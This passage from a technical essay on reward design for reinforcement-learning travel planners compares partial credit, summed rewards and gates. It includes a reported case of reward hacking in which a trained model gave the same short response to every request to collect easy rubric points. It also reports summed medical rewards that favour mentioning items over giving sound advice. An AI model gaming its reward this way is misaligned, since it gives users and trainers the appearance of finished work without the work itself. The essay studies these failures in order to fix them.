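GPT-5, without this training, scored 21.2%. The 32B model's results under the four rewards were statistically indistinguishable. The 8B model depended heavily on partial credit. Three of its five runs collapsed under stage 2, and all five collapsed under stage 3. With stage 1 rewards and longer training (3,000 steps for the 8B model and 2,000 for the 32B model), the two scored almost the same, at 56.4% and 56.9%. The 8B model reached 90% of the 32B model's peak with less than a third of the computation.

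After training, going over budget remained one of the two most persistent failures in both models, even though they had a calculator and a reward for staying within the limit. The 8B model's other persistent failure was inventing places, and the 32B model's was choosing lodgings that didn't qualify, for example because of a minimum stay.

### How often a group contains a success

The collapse of the 8B model is expected under group-relative training, because a model learns nothing from a group of plans that all get the same reward. If 5% of a model's plans succeed and the reward is all-or-nothing, all eight plans in a group fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so only about a third of groups contain a success. When exactly one of the eight plans succeeds, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38.

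Three experiments rewarded models only for complete success, from very different starting rates. In one of them, *CARL* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on TravelPlanner's 45 training requests and gave it the travel information instead of making it search. The third column below applies the same calculation to each starting rate. It assumes all requests are equally difficult, so the true shares would be somewhat lower.

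| Model | Pass rate at the start | Groups of eight with a success | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planner-R1*, 8B | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| *Planner-R1*, 32B | 0.6% | 5% | 44.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, 8B | 2.2% | 16% | 45.0% |
| Wu and colleagues, 1.5B | 6.9% | 44% | 33.8% |
| Wu and colleagues, 3B | 12.2% | 65% | 46.6% |
| Wu and colleagues, 7B | 19.7% | 83% | 60.9% |

The final scores aren't comparable, because the models, training data and test requests differ. But the table suggests that a model needs very few early successes to learn. Qwen3-8B appears twice, with the same kind of reward. It learned nothing when it had to search for information and almost never succeeded. When it already had the information, it started at 2.2% and reached 45.0%.

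The failed 8B runs in Planner-R1 had a more basic problem than the budget. The model produced no valid plans on the test requests before training, and it still produced none after training with a reward for success alone. Stage 1 gives some reward to any correctly formatted plan that passes at least one check, so an occasional valid plan during training was presumably enough for the model to start learning.

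Trainers can also supply early successes by mixing easy requests with difficult ones, as Wu and colleagues did in addition to starting with imitation. Their 3B model scored 49.9% when trained on a mixture, 45.3% on easy requests only, and 25.9% on hard requests only. They attribute the last result to the rarity of successful plans. The model trained on hard requests met all of the user's constraints almost as often as the one trained on the mixture (47.2% of plans against 51.0%), but it passed all eight commonsense checks far less often (48.4% against 83.0%).

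Measuring how far a plan misses a constraint also helps. TravelPlanner's budget check treats a plan that is one dollar over budget the same as one that is a thousand dollars over. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) subtracts a penalty proportional to the overspend, so two over-budget plans can earn different rewards.

Qi and colleagues added a signal that doesn't depend on success at all. They calculate how likely the model is to write its plan given the full request, and how likely it would be if the constraints were missing from the request. The further apart the two probability distributions are, the larger the bonus:

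$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x_{\setminus C})\right]$$

The first term is 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise, $x$ is the request, $x_{\setminus C}$ is the request without its constraints, and α is 0.001. The idea resembles the attribution test by Xie and colleagues, but uses the measured influence as a reward. With the bonus, the pass rate on the 180 validation requests rose from 45.0% to 56.1%, which is 20 more successful plans. The bonus rewards the constraints' influence on the plan even if the plan violates them. A model that responded to a low budget by choosing more expensive hotels would also earn it, so training still depends on the pass-or-fail term to distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

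### Four rewards at three sizes

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of check-based rewards. Their SUM, MACRO and SUCCESS rewards correspond to stages 1, 2 and 3 of Planner-R1. CURRICULUM uses SUM for the first two passes through the training requests, MACRO for the next two and SUCCESS for the last. They applied all four to Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and kept the data and other settings the same. These are the final pass rates on the test requests:

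| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| SUM | 33.1 | 47.0 | **62.8** |
| MACRO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| SUCCESS | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| CURRICULUM | **34.9** | **49.9** | 57.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the best reward depends on model size, because small models need a gradual shift from partial credit to rewards for success, while larger ones can use partial credit throughout. They also conclude that rewarding success alone is suboptimal because it never ranked first.

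The differences are too small to support either conclusion. Wu and colleagues report one score for each setting and no repeated runs. With 1,000 test requests, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about two points from the random choice of requests alone. Variation between training runs adds more. In Planner-R1, the narrowest interval for a setting that learned anything was ±4.3 points for an average of five runs, which implies that single runs typically differed from the average by three to five points. One of its 32B runs dropped from 44% to 26% during training and then rose to 51%. Wu and colleagues' runs may have been steadier, since their models had already learned by imitation, but the 1.1-point lead of CURRICULUM over SUCCESS at 1.5B could easily be noise. Even the 5.8-point gap between SUM and CURRICULUM at 7B needs to be confirmed with repeated runs. If all four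 rewards were equally good, there would still be a 42% chance that SUCCESS came first at none of the three sizes.

Planner-R1 also reports the opposite pattern for the staged reward. Its smaller model did worse with all three stages in turn than with partial credit throughout, and its larger model had its highest average with the staged reward. The two studies used different models and starting points, so neither result refutes the other, but together they give little reason to match the reward to the model's size in the way Wu and colleagues recommend.

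Every reward clearly beat imitation, raising every model's score by at least 23 points, four times the largest gap between rewards. For the 1.5B model, changing how it sampled plans also made more difference than changing the reward. With MACRO, its score rose from 30.1% to 36.9% under DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all equal, and to 37.5% under ARPO, which starts extra attempts at points where the model is uncertain. These results also come from single runs, and the advantage disappeared in the larger models.

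Most of the remaining failures involve the user's constraints. After training with SUM, 87.4% of the 7B model's plans passed every commonsense check, but only 66.5% met all the user's constraints. Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-4o.

### Where TravelPlanner scores stand

The 62.8% from Wu and colleagues, published in March 2026, is the highest of these scores for a model that searches the database itself and plans without a program restricting its choices. Other systems restrict the model's choices during planning. Bui and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and used a program to reject any booking that would break the budget. Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, did no training but removed options that broke the constraints before the model chose.

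| System | Requests | Help while planning | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in *Planner-R1* | 1,000 test | None | 21.2% |
| Bui and colleagues, 8B | 1,000 test | Program blocks overspending | 52.7% |
| *Planner-R1*, 32B | 1,000 test | None | 56.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, 7B | 1,000 test | None | 62.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, 8B | 180 validation | Travel information supplied | 56.1% |
| Jeong and colleagues, GPT-4o | 180 validation | Options that break constraints removed | 65.6% |

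Systems that rely more on programs score even higher. Lu and colleagues reached 87.2% on the validation requests by checking every piece of a plan and retrying, and Planner-R1 cites 93.9% for a system that passes the constraints to a mathematical solver. Wu and colleagues measured 11.8% for Kimi-K2.5, a large, open, general-purpose model without special training. Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5 are both well behind the best models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what a model without special training could do now.

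### The same response to every request

Persuasive writing doesn't affect a checking script's score, but a model can still exploit the way the script awards points. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on TravelPlanner. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a reward based on the benchmark's original rubric, which scores the easy constraints first and the hard ones only if a plan satisfies all the easy ones. The training curve rose steadily, but when the researchers read the model's outputs, they found that it was giving essentially the same response to every request.

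One traveller wanted a seven-day trip from Punta Gorda to three Wisconsin cities for $5,700. In its reasoning, the model listed the searches it should make for flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, but its only action was to call the planning tool with a short restatement of the request, which ended the conversation. Responses like this satisfied some basic constraints, and those easy points made up nearly all of the reward.

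This is *reward hacking*, gaining reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The order of the checks encouraged it. A model that had already collected some easy points would earn nothing for finding restaurants with the right cuisine until it had satisfied every easy constraint.

Penaloza and colleagues repaired the reward by pairing each easy constraint with the corresponding hard one. The scripts now test each easy constraint separately and, if the plan satisfies it, immediately test the hard one. For example, they check the traveller's dietary restrictions as soon as the plan has a restaurant. Improving one part of the trip therefore earns reward even if the rest is still wrong. With the repaired reward, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's average score over three runs from 17.6% to 25.1%. That score isn't comparable with the final pass rates above, since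 the same team's scoring gives an untrained Qwen3-8B 23.6%.

The problem also arose in a customer-service benchmark, where the same researchers had to remove a tool for transferring customers to human staff because it consistently led to reward hacking.

Rewarding only complete success would prevent this trick, provided the final check is sound, because easy points would no longer count. But it would also bring back the problem of groups in which no plan succeeds. Partial credit lets weak models learn, but it also lets them earn reward without producing a usable plan, so trainers have to read the plans as well as watch the reward.

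### Wishes that earn nothing

The main objection to this approach is that it gives no reward for meeting wishes that nobody has turned into a check. Even with partial credit, the couple's exhausting plan B earns the same full 5 points as plan A. If a model passes 90% of the time on some kind of request, all eight plans pass in 43% of groups, and pace has no influence on training in those groups.

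A pass-or-fail budget check could even make plans worse. A 900-dollar trip gets the same reward as a 1,640-dollar one and is less likely to exceed the limit by mistake, so training might teach a model to book poorer hotels than the couple could afford. This wouldn't be visible in the pass rates from these experiments. Whether the checks lower quality or leave it unchanged, the critics propose adding a preference score, perhaps one that counts only if the plan is feasible.

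Supporters can reply that training for feasibility may improve quality anyway, as experiments on the TripScore travel benchmark suggest. Some checks already cover things travellers care about, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. A model that has learned to search thoroughly and track costs should also have more good options to choose from.

The evidence that such skills carry over to other tasks is mixed. After 2,000 steps of training on TravelPlanner, Planner-R1's 32B model improved from 11.3% to 19.5% on the trip-planning part of Natural Plan, a separate benchmark, and from 28.0% to 33.9% on customer-service tasks. Wu and colleagues tested their 7B models on factual questions that require searching Wikipedia. Training with SUM lowered the average score from 41.9% to 36.7%, while MACRO raised it to 42.9%. All of these tests have right answers or definite goals, so the gains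 don't show that the trips became more enjoyable.

Supporters can also point out that a wish becomes checkable once someone states it. If the couple ask for at most three attractions a day, a script can check the count. This doesn't help with wishes they haven't thought to mention, such as the relaxed pace they left out of their original request.

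## The case for adding the scores, and the case for a gate

A trainer who wants the model to learn the couple's relaxed pace can score it and add the score to the reward for passing checks:

$$R = H + wS$$

Some trainers add the scores as *H* + *wS*, where *H* is the reward from the checks, *S* is the preference score, and the weight *w* sets how much the preference score counts. Others use a *gate*, a rule that withholds or shrinks the preference reward until a plan meets its hard constraints. The choice matters because a plain sum allows *compensation*, in which a plan can make up for a failed requirement by scoring well on others.

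People often want a gain on one preference to make up for a loss on another. The couple might accept a longer walk to dinner in return for a quieter hotel, and weights can express that trade. Adding the scores also gives the model something to learn from in nearly every group of plans. If all eight plans for a request pass every check, the preference score still separates the relaxed ones from the tiring ones. If all eight fail the same check, a sum still favours the most relaxed plan, while a strict gate gives none of them any preference reward. The trainer also has only a weight to set and doesn't need to choose a threshold.

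Making a trip more relaxing doesn't make it affordable, so nobody argues that a high score for relaxation should make up for exceeding the budget. Supporters of adding the scores can answer that a suitable weight prevents this.

### When a sum protects a constraint

Suppose one plan is feasible and another breaks a constraint. In the worst case, the feasible plan has the lowest possible preference score and the other has the highest. If δ is the smallest hard reward that a plan can lose through a violation, the feasible plan still earns more when

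$$\delta > w\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

Breaking any one constraint must lower the total score by more than preferences can raise it. The couple's request has ten checks, so if *H* is the share passed, each check is worth 0.1. A pace score that runs from 0 to 1 then needs a weight below 0.1.

A weight that small might seem to make pace irrelevant, but group-relative training rescales it. If all the plans in a group pass every check, *H* is the same for all of them and drops out when the formula subtracts the mean. The weight then appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

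$$A_i = \frac{wS_i - w\,\mathrm{mean}(S)}{w\,\mathrm{std}(S)} = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S)}$$

In these groups, the model learns as much about pace with a weight of 0.05 as with a weight of 1. Trainers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, such as the 0.0001 in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), which breaks the cancellation only when the weight is extremely small. The best argument for adding the scores is that a small weight puts constraints first when some plans fail and still gives preferences their full effect when none do.

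The trainer can also increase the penalty for violations. Under Planner-R1's stage 1 reward, a plan for the couple that passes every check earns 5 points, and the best plan with one failure earns 2.875. A failure therefore loses at least 2.125 points, so adding a pace score from 0 to 1, even at full weight, could not lift a plan with a failure above one that passes every check.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) builds a similar limit into the reward. It combines a program's right-or-wrong verdict with a reward model's score, and normalises the scores separately for right and wrong answers so that they stay within bounds. The limit is useful because the reward model makes mistakes. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher about 79% of the time on average. The TripScore benchmark also keeps infeasible plans below feasible ones, by giving them a fixed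 floor score.

The condition ranks individual plans, but a model learns habits that affect many plans. Suppose each violation lowers the reward by 0.1, the preference weight is 0.09, and a habit of booking pleasanter hotels raises the preference score by 0.5 on every trip. The habit then adds 0.045 to the reward each time, so it raises the average reward unless it makes overspending at least 45 percentage points more likely. To discourage such risks, the penalty for a violation has to be many times the likely preference gain.

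### What group normalisation does to the sum

When some plans in a group fail, the influence of each term depends on how much it varies within the group. If σ is a standard deviation and *z* is a score after subtracting its group mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the advantage of plan *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_R}\,z_{H,i} + \frac{w\,\sigma_S}{\sigma_R}\,z_{S,i}$$

The four plans from the GRPO example show the effect. Plans A and B pass all ten checks, but B has six attractions a day. Plan C is 90 dollars over budget and plan D lacks the Italian dinner. The pace scores follow the Trip+ rule for a relaxed pace. The last three columns give the advantages under different ways of adding the scores.

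| Plan | Checks | Pace | Sum, *w* = 1 | Sum, *w* = 0.05 | Each score normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | +0.74 | +1.51 | +1.58 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 | −1.72 | +0.30 | −0.73 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | +0.49 | −0.90 | −0.42 |
| D | 0.9 | 1 | +0.49 | −0.90 | −0.42 |

With a weight of 1 on the pace score, training encourages plan C, which the couple can't afford, and strongly discourages plan B, which is within their budget. The pace scores have a standard deviation of 0.43 and the check scores only 0.05, so the combined score depends almost entirely on pace. Lowering the weight to 0.05 restores the right order.

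Researchers in other fields have described the same problem. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, warns that the reward components that vary most can dominate the sum. *MO-GRPO* (2025) found that a model trained with GRPO on several rewards may improve one while worsening the others, and proposes rescaling each reward by its variance.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simpler example, in which two answers are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer passes neither, GRPO gives the pair the same advantages whether the other passes one or both. GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them, so passing both counts for twice as much as passing one. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) also normalises before adding, so that the weights on constraints keep their relative influence.

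Even with separate normalisation, an infeasible plan can still outrank a feasible one. In the last column of the table, plan B ranks below the two infeasible plans because checks and pace now count equally, and B is the only plan with a bad pace score. Halving the weight on pace would raise B to +0.13 and lower C and D to −0.71. More generally, if the hard reward is pass-or-fail, the normalised hard scores of passing and failing plans differ by at least 2, while two normalised preference scores in a group of *G* plans differ by at most √(2*G*). For a group of eight, that maximum is 4, so any preference weight below 0.5 keeps every feasible plan ahead of every infeasible one.

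Preference scores that rise and fall together also reinforce one another, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* shows for normalised rewards. If a trainer adds separate scores for pace, rest and length of day, a slow itinerary may do well on all three, and the scores' combined weight could exceed the safe limit.

When every plan is feasible, dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies errors in the preference score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped when rewards were continuous and noisy, but made little difference in mathematics with exact pass-or-fail rewards. But when Liu and colleagues removed it while training a small model to call software tools, the share of answers in the required format was 0%, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO. Without the division, a small preference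 weight no longer cancels, so a weight of 0.05 would make pace a minor concern.

Groups in which every plan fails are another difficulty. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), a study of instructions with several constraints, points out that a group that fails every constraint can get the same advantages as one that meets them all. If eight trips all fail only the budget check, adding the scores still reinforces the most relaxed one. The model might learn something useful about pace, but it also becomes more likely to write that over-budget trip.

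### Compensation in medicine and mathematics

The closest studies of compensation come from outside planning. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions. A language-model judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. The paper then measured coverage, which is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. It also measured appropriateness, which is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

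| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions that void them | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the sum of the scores raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. Edits to the untrained model's answers show why this happens. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

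Changing the weights didn't help. Grouping the same criteria, and counting each group only if all its criteria held, recovered about a third of the loss. This suggests that summing itself caused part of the damage. The groups may not need to be pass-or-fail, since a version that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, nearly the same as the best pass-or-fail version. Summing doesn't always do harm, since training on a sum raised appropriateness by 16 points in creative and other writing.

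The medical result applies only partly to travel. A model can earn credit for a medical criterion by mentioning something, but it can't pass a budget check by mentioning the budget. In both fields, though, some requirements are harder to meet than others. If the Italian dinner and the budget earn the same reward, the model can earn it more easily by including the dinner than by staying within the budget.

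All-or-nothing groups also weaken the incentive to fix a single fault. If criteria are independent, making one more likely to pass raises the expected reward in proportion to the chance that all the others pass. With ten checks that each pass 90% of the time, that chance is 39%. If each passes half the time, it is 0.2%, so a weak model gains almost nothing from learning to keep to the budget. When the medical researchers merged all their criteria into one group, the answers within about two-thirds of the sets of answers received identical rewards.

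Fan, Wu and colleagues explain in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) why equally weighted criteria may not have equal influence. They define a criterion's gain as a judge's average score when an answer meets the criterion minus the average when it doesn't. If a judge adds 0.8 for a quiet hotel but only 0.2 for a relaxed pace, the hotel counts four times as much.

When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that the gains were equal, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. This happened partly because dividing by a small gain also enlarges the errors in that criterion's score. They got better rankings by clipping extreme scores, which limits the difference any one criterion can create between two answers. For a travel reward, clipping also helps by limiting the preference gain that a violation has to outweigh.

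Liu and colleagues compared weights with a gate on mathematics problems with a length limit of 4,000 tokens (word pieces). One reward was for a correct answer and the other was for staying within the limit, which was much easier. The model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its accuracy dropped. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. They then tried a gate, giving the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows the results for a seven-billion-parameter model on AIME, a competition exam.

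| Reward | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Gate, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Sum, each reward normalised first | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gate, each reward normalised first | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate raised accuracy and let more answers run over the length limit, as expected when correctness comes first. Combined with separate normalisation, it raised accuracy on three of the five exams, left it unchanged on one and lowered it slightly on another. With ordinary GRPO, the gate improved accuracy only on AIME. Changing the weight on length also had a steadier effect once the gate was in place. A gate can therefore be used to put correctness ahead of length, and a weight to adjust how much length counts after that.

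*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter gate for questions about images. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Programs check the criteria that have definite answers, and a language model judges the rest. Average scores on 15 benchmarks were 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than with verifiable rewards alone. The method also changed the criteria and how they were scored, so the gate may have contributed only part of the gain.

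### A smooth gate for travel plans

In travel planning, Wang and colleagues tested a gate in *TourPlanner*, a system built at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. It narrows down the places to consider, then has several language-model agents with different priorities propose and review a plan for each day. Another model call merges the best proposals into what they call a consensus plan. Finally, a separate model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, rewrites the whole plan. Reinforcement learning trains only this last model, the refiner, with the reward

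$$R = R_{\text{hard}} + \alpha(\eta)\,R_{\text{soft}}, \qquad \alpha(\eta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-28(\eta-0.75)}}$$

The hard score η runs from 0 to 1. It is the average of two parts:

- Feasibility is the average of two pass-or-fail checks, that everything in the plan exists in the database and that no essential detail is missing.
- Rationality is the average of four, that no restaurant repeats, no attraction repeats, visits last a suitable time, and each visit falls within opening hours.

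The hard reward is 2η. The soft reward adds a budget score from 0 to 1, a route score from 0 to 1 and a reward model's preference score from −1 to 1. The multiplier α follows an S-shaped curve, close to 0 for low hard scores and close to 1 for high ones. It reaches one half at the threshold of 0.75, and the slope of 28 makes the change steep.

For a plan with a soft reward of 2, the formula gives:

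| Failed checks | η | α | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.999 | 4.00 |
| One rationality check | 0.875 | 0.971 | 3.69 |
| Two rationality checks, or one feasibility check | 0.75 | 0.500 | 2.50 |
| Three rationality checks, or one of each kind | 0.625 | 0.029 | 1.31 |

A plan that fails several checks loses most of its preference reward, but a plan that fails just one rationality check, for example by sending the couple to a museum that is closed when they arrive, keeps 97% of it. The failure also lowers the plan's hard reward by 0.25. If its preference reward before the multiplier rises from 2 to about 2.32, the plan earns as much as one that passes every check with a preference reward of 2. Under plain addition, the preference reward would have to rise by 0.25, so the gate barely increases the gain needed to offset a single failure of this kind.

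The gate lets flawed plans through because its threshold of 0.75 is too low. A single rationality failure lowers η by only 0.125, so a plan that fails one check can still be well above the threshold. If the threshold were 0.9375, halfway between a perfect score and one failure, the multiplier would be 0.85 for a perfect plan and 0.15 for a plan with one rationality failure. With the maximum soft reward of 3, the flawed plan would then earn 2.19, and a sound plan would beat it with any soft reward above about 0.23.

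The gate gives the budget no protection at all, because the budget is in the soft term. If a plan costs *C* and the limit is *B*, the budget score is

$$S_{\text{budget}} = \begin{cases} C/B & \text{if } C \le B\\ \max\left(0,\; 1-\dfrac{C-B}{B}\right) & \text{if } C > B\end{cases}$$

The score rises with the plan's cost up to the limit, then falls at the same rate beyond it. With the couple's limit of $1,700, trips costing $1,610 and $1,790 both score 0.947, although the couple can afford only the first. A $1,580 trip, which they can also afford, scores lower than both.

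Wang and colleagues want plans to use the full budget, which would avoid the needlessly cheap trips that a pass-or-fail check might allow. But raising a plan's cost from 900 to 1,640 dollars adds 0.44 to its soft reward, which is more than the plan loses for a visit outside opening hours. When they evaluate finished plans, they treat the budget as pass-or-fail. They also check meal prices, which have no separate term in the training reward.

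### What the ablation found

Wang and colleagues compared the gate with plain addition and with an untrained refiner on the TripTailor benchmark. The first row below shows the consensus plan before any rewriting. A plan counts towards the final pass rate if it passes every check and its route is at most 1.5 times as long as the original itinerary's. The surpassing rate is the share of plans that a language-model judge, Gemini 3 Pro, rated at least as good as the original.

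| Plan | Passed all feasibility checks | Passed all rationality checks | Final pass rate | Surpassing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus plan | 100.0% | 89.4% | 55.4% | 24.1% |
| Rewritten, no training | 93.4% | 81.3% | 47.1% | 29.0% |
| Rewritten, plain addition | 99.1% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 29.3% |
| Rewritten, gate | 100.0% | 88.7% | 56.1% | 30.2% |

Macro rationality was 67.9% with addition and 88.7% with the gate, a difference far too large to be explained by the choice of 703 test requests. Addition produced the most compact routes, with an average distance between stops 1.91 times that of the original itineraries, compared with 2.15 times for the gate. Training with addition therefore improved something the soft term rewarded while more plans failed the checks, as expected if a higher soft score can compensate for a failed check.

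The gate's other gains are less clear. The final pass rate was 0.7 points higher than the consensus plan's, a difference of about five plans. The surpassing rate rose by 6.1 points, but rewriting the plans with an untrained model accounted for 4.9 of those points. With this many requests, differences in these two rates have a standard error of two to three points. Much of the effect of gated training was to repair damage from the rewriting, by raising macro rationality from 81.3% to 88.7%.

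The comparison also used a sum that was very unlikely to protect the constraints. One rationality failure lowers the hard reward by 0.25, while the soft reward can vary by 4 points. The condition for safe addition therefore requires a soft weight below about 0.06, but Wang and colleagues used 1. Their result shows that a gate can work better than a badly weighted sum, but leaves open whether it works better than a well-weighted one.

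The formula also doesn't fully explain the size of the gap. The gate hardly changes the reward for plans with one failed rationality check, and the plans that failed under addition missed only about one and a half checks on average. Plans with two failures may account for part of the difference, since the gate halves their preference reward. Variation between training runs could also contribute, as the comparison has only one result for each reward. A breakdown by check would help, especially for budget and meal prices, which the gate doesn't cover.

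### Zero for any violation

The Chinese transport company DiDi uses a much stricter reward. *DeepTravel* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that searches for flights, trains, hotels and sights. DiDi has offered it in its business travel app since June 2025. During training, a verifier first checks the whole trip, including the order of events, the geography and the user's requirements, and any violation makes the reward zero. If the trip passes, the verifier compares the plan with the result of every search the model made, and the reward is 1 only if all the details match.

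Under this reward, a plan can't make up for a failed requirement with strengths elsewhere, but the model also can't learn which of two acceptable trips is better. A personal wish counts only if the verifier treats it as a requirement. The verifier is also a language model, DeepSeek-R1, working from written criteria. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 82% of 200 plans. Ning and colleagues estimate its accuracy at 89% after correcting for the reviewers' mistakes. A wrong verdict can give a sound plan a reward of 0 or a bad plan a reward of 1.

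To deal with groups in which every plan fails, they first train the model to imitate about 1,000 successful examples. They also store each request for which all eight plans failed and retry it later, when the model may have improved. They discard groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 or less. With eight pass-or-fail rewards, those are exactly the groups in which all plans pass or all fail, since a single success gives one of 0.33.

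Retrying failed requests mattered most on difficult trips. For an eight-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on hard requests without personal constraints was 20.2% with retries and 8.8% without. On easy requests, the rates were 54.3% and 51.0%. The same kind of language-model verifier supplied both the training reward and these scores, so some of the gain could reflect learning what the verifier accepts. Human reviewers passed 70% of plans with retries and 66% without, a smaller difference than the verifier found on hard requests.

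The gate's first stage, the check on the whole trip, seems to matter less than its second, the comparison with search results. Removing the first lowered the pass rate on those hard requests to 18.2%, while removing the second lowered it to 5.3%. The first stage also saves computation by rejecting bad plans before the detailed comparison.

### A gate on format alone

At the other extreme, Cheng, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior2Trip*, gate only on whether the plan has the right format. Their planner has to infer preferences from a history of about 40 actions, such as clicks, favourites and bookings, which a language model generated from artificial user profiles. Its reward is

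$$R = P_{\text{action}} + R_{\text{format}}\,(R_{\text{commonsense}} + R_{\text{preference}})$$

The format term is 0 or 1, and an invalid action, such as a faulty search, loses 1 point. For a correctly formatted plan, the reward adds the commonsense and preference scores, so a plan that suits the traveller's taste can earn reward even if it can't be carried out.

The average final pass rate was 4.7% for a model with eight billion parameters and 6.2% for one with 14 billion. The larger model's results, compared with those of the same model trained only to imitate examples, show which term improved most:

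| Difficulty | Commonsense checks passed: imitation | Commonsense checks passed: reinforcement learning | Preference checks passed: imitation | Preference checks passed: reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.7% | 59.8% | 17.8% | 27.9% |
| Medium | 59.0% | 59.3% | 29.0% | 40.3% |
| Hard | 55.2% | 59.4% | 33.2% | 41.2% |

Preference scores were 8 to 11 points higher with reinforcement learning, while commonsense scores were at most 4 points higher. On easy requests, 27.9% of plans met the traveller's preference, but about three-quarters of those failed at least one other check, so only 7.3% of all plans met the preference and passed every other check.

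Adding the scores would produce this pattern if preferences were the easier way to gain reward. Cheng and colleagues instead suggest that imitation already teaches the commonsense rules, which never change, but not preferences, which vary from one traveller to the next. Their experiments can't show which explanation is right, because they removed the memory, the penalty for invalid actions and another training detail but never changed the gate. General-purpose models without this training also rarely passed all the commonsense checks at once, so the task is hard whatever the reward.

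### Strict gates and smooth gates

The usual objection to a strict gate is that a model learns nothing when every plan fails. This applies to DeepTravel, where the gate controls the whole reward, but a trainer can gate the preference score alone:

$$R = H + \mathbf{1}[\text{all checks pass}]\;wS, \qquad S \ge 0$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a feasible plan and 0 otherwise. Partial credit in *H* still separates a plan that fails one check from a plan that fails four, and no preference score can offset a violation, whatever the weight. This formula also avoids a problem that Penaloza and colleagues had to fix in TravelPlanner's original scoring, where a plan had to pass the easy checks before it could earn reward for the hard ones.

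The preference score must not be negative. If a feasible plan had a score of −0.5, failing a check could increase its reward by removing the deduction. TourPlanner's soft reward can fall below zero, but only for very poor plans, because a bad score from the reward model has to outweigh both the budget and route scores. Adding a constant to the preference score would fix the problem.

Errors in the checks are a better reason to prefer a smooth gate. Suppose a plan faces thirteen checks, and each wrongly fails 2% of sound plans. If the errors are independent, a strict gate withholds preference reward from 23% of sound plans. A smooth gate would withhold only part of that reward. But it also gives some reward to plans with real violations, so it makes most sense for checks that often go wrong and is unnecessary for a budget total that a program calculates from known prices.

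Even with a strict gate, a trainer has to choose the preference weight with the failure rate in mind, because the weight affects how much risk the reward favors. Suppose a feasible plan earns 1 plus its weighted preference score, and an infeasible one earns nothing. A safer model produces feasible plans 90% of the time, with a preference score of 0.4. A riskier model produces them 75% of the time, with a score of 0.9. At a weight of 1, the riskier model has the higher average reward, 1.43 against 1.26. At a weight of 0.2, the safer model does, 0.97 against 0.89.

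With a small weight on preferences, a safe sum is almost the same reward as the strict gate on preferences. The two give identical advantages when every plan in a group is feasible, and both rank feasible plans first when only some are. They differ when every plan fails, because only the sum still rewards preferences. An experiment could test whether that helps by training the same planner separately with each reward, counting the budget as a hard constraint in both, and repeating the runs. If what the planner learns about pace from unaffordable trips carries over to affordable ones, the sum should produce better feasible plans early in training. If the planner mainly learns to make unaffordable trips more attractive, the gate should reach a high pass rate sooner.

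## The case for enforcing constraints outside the model

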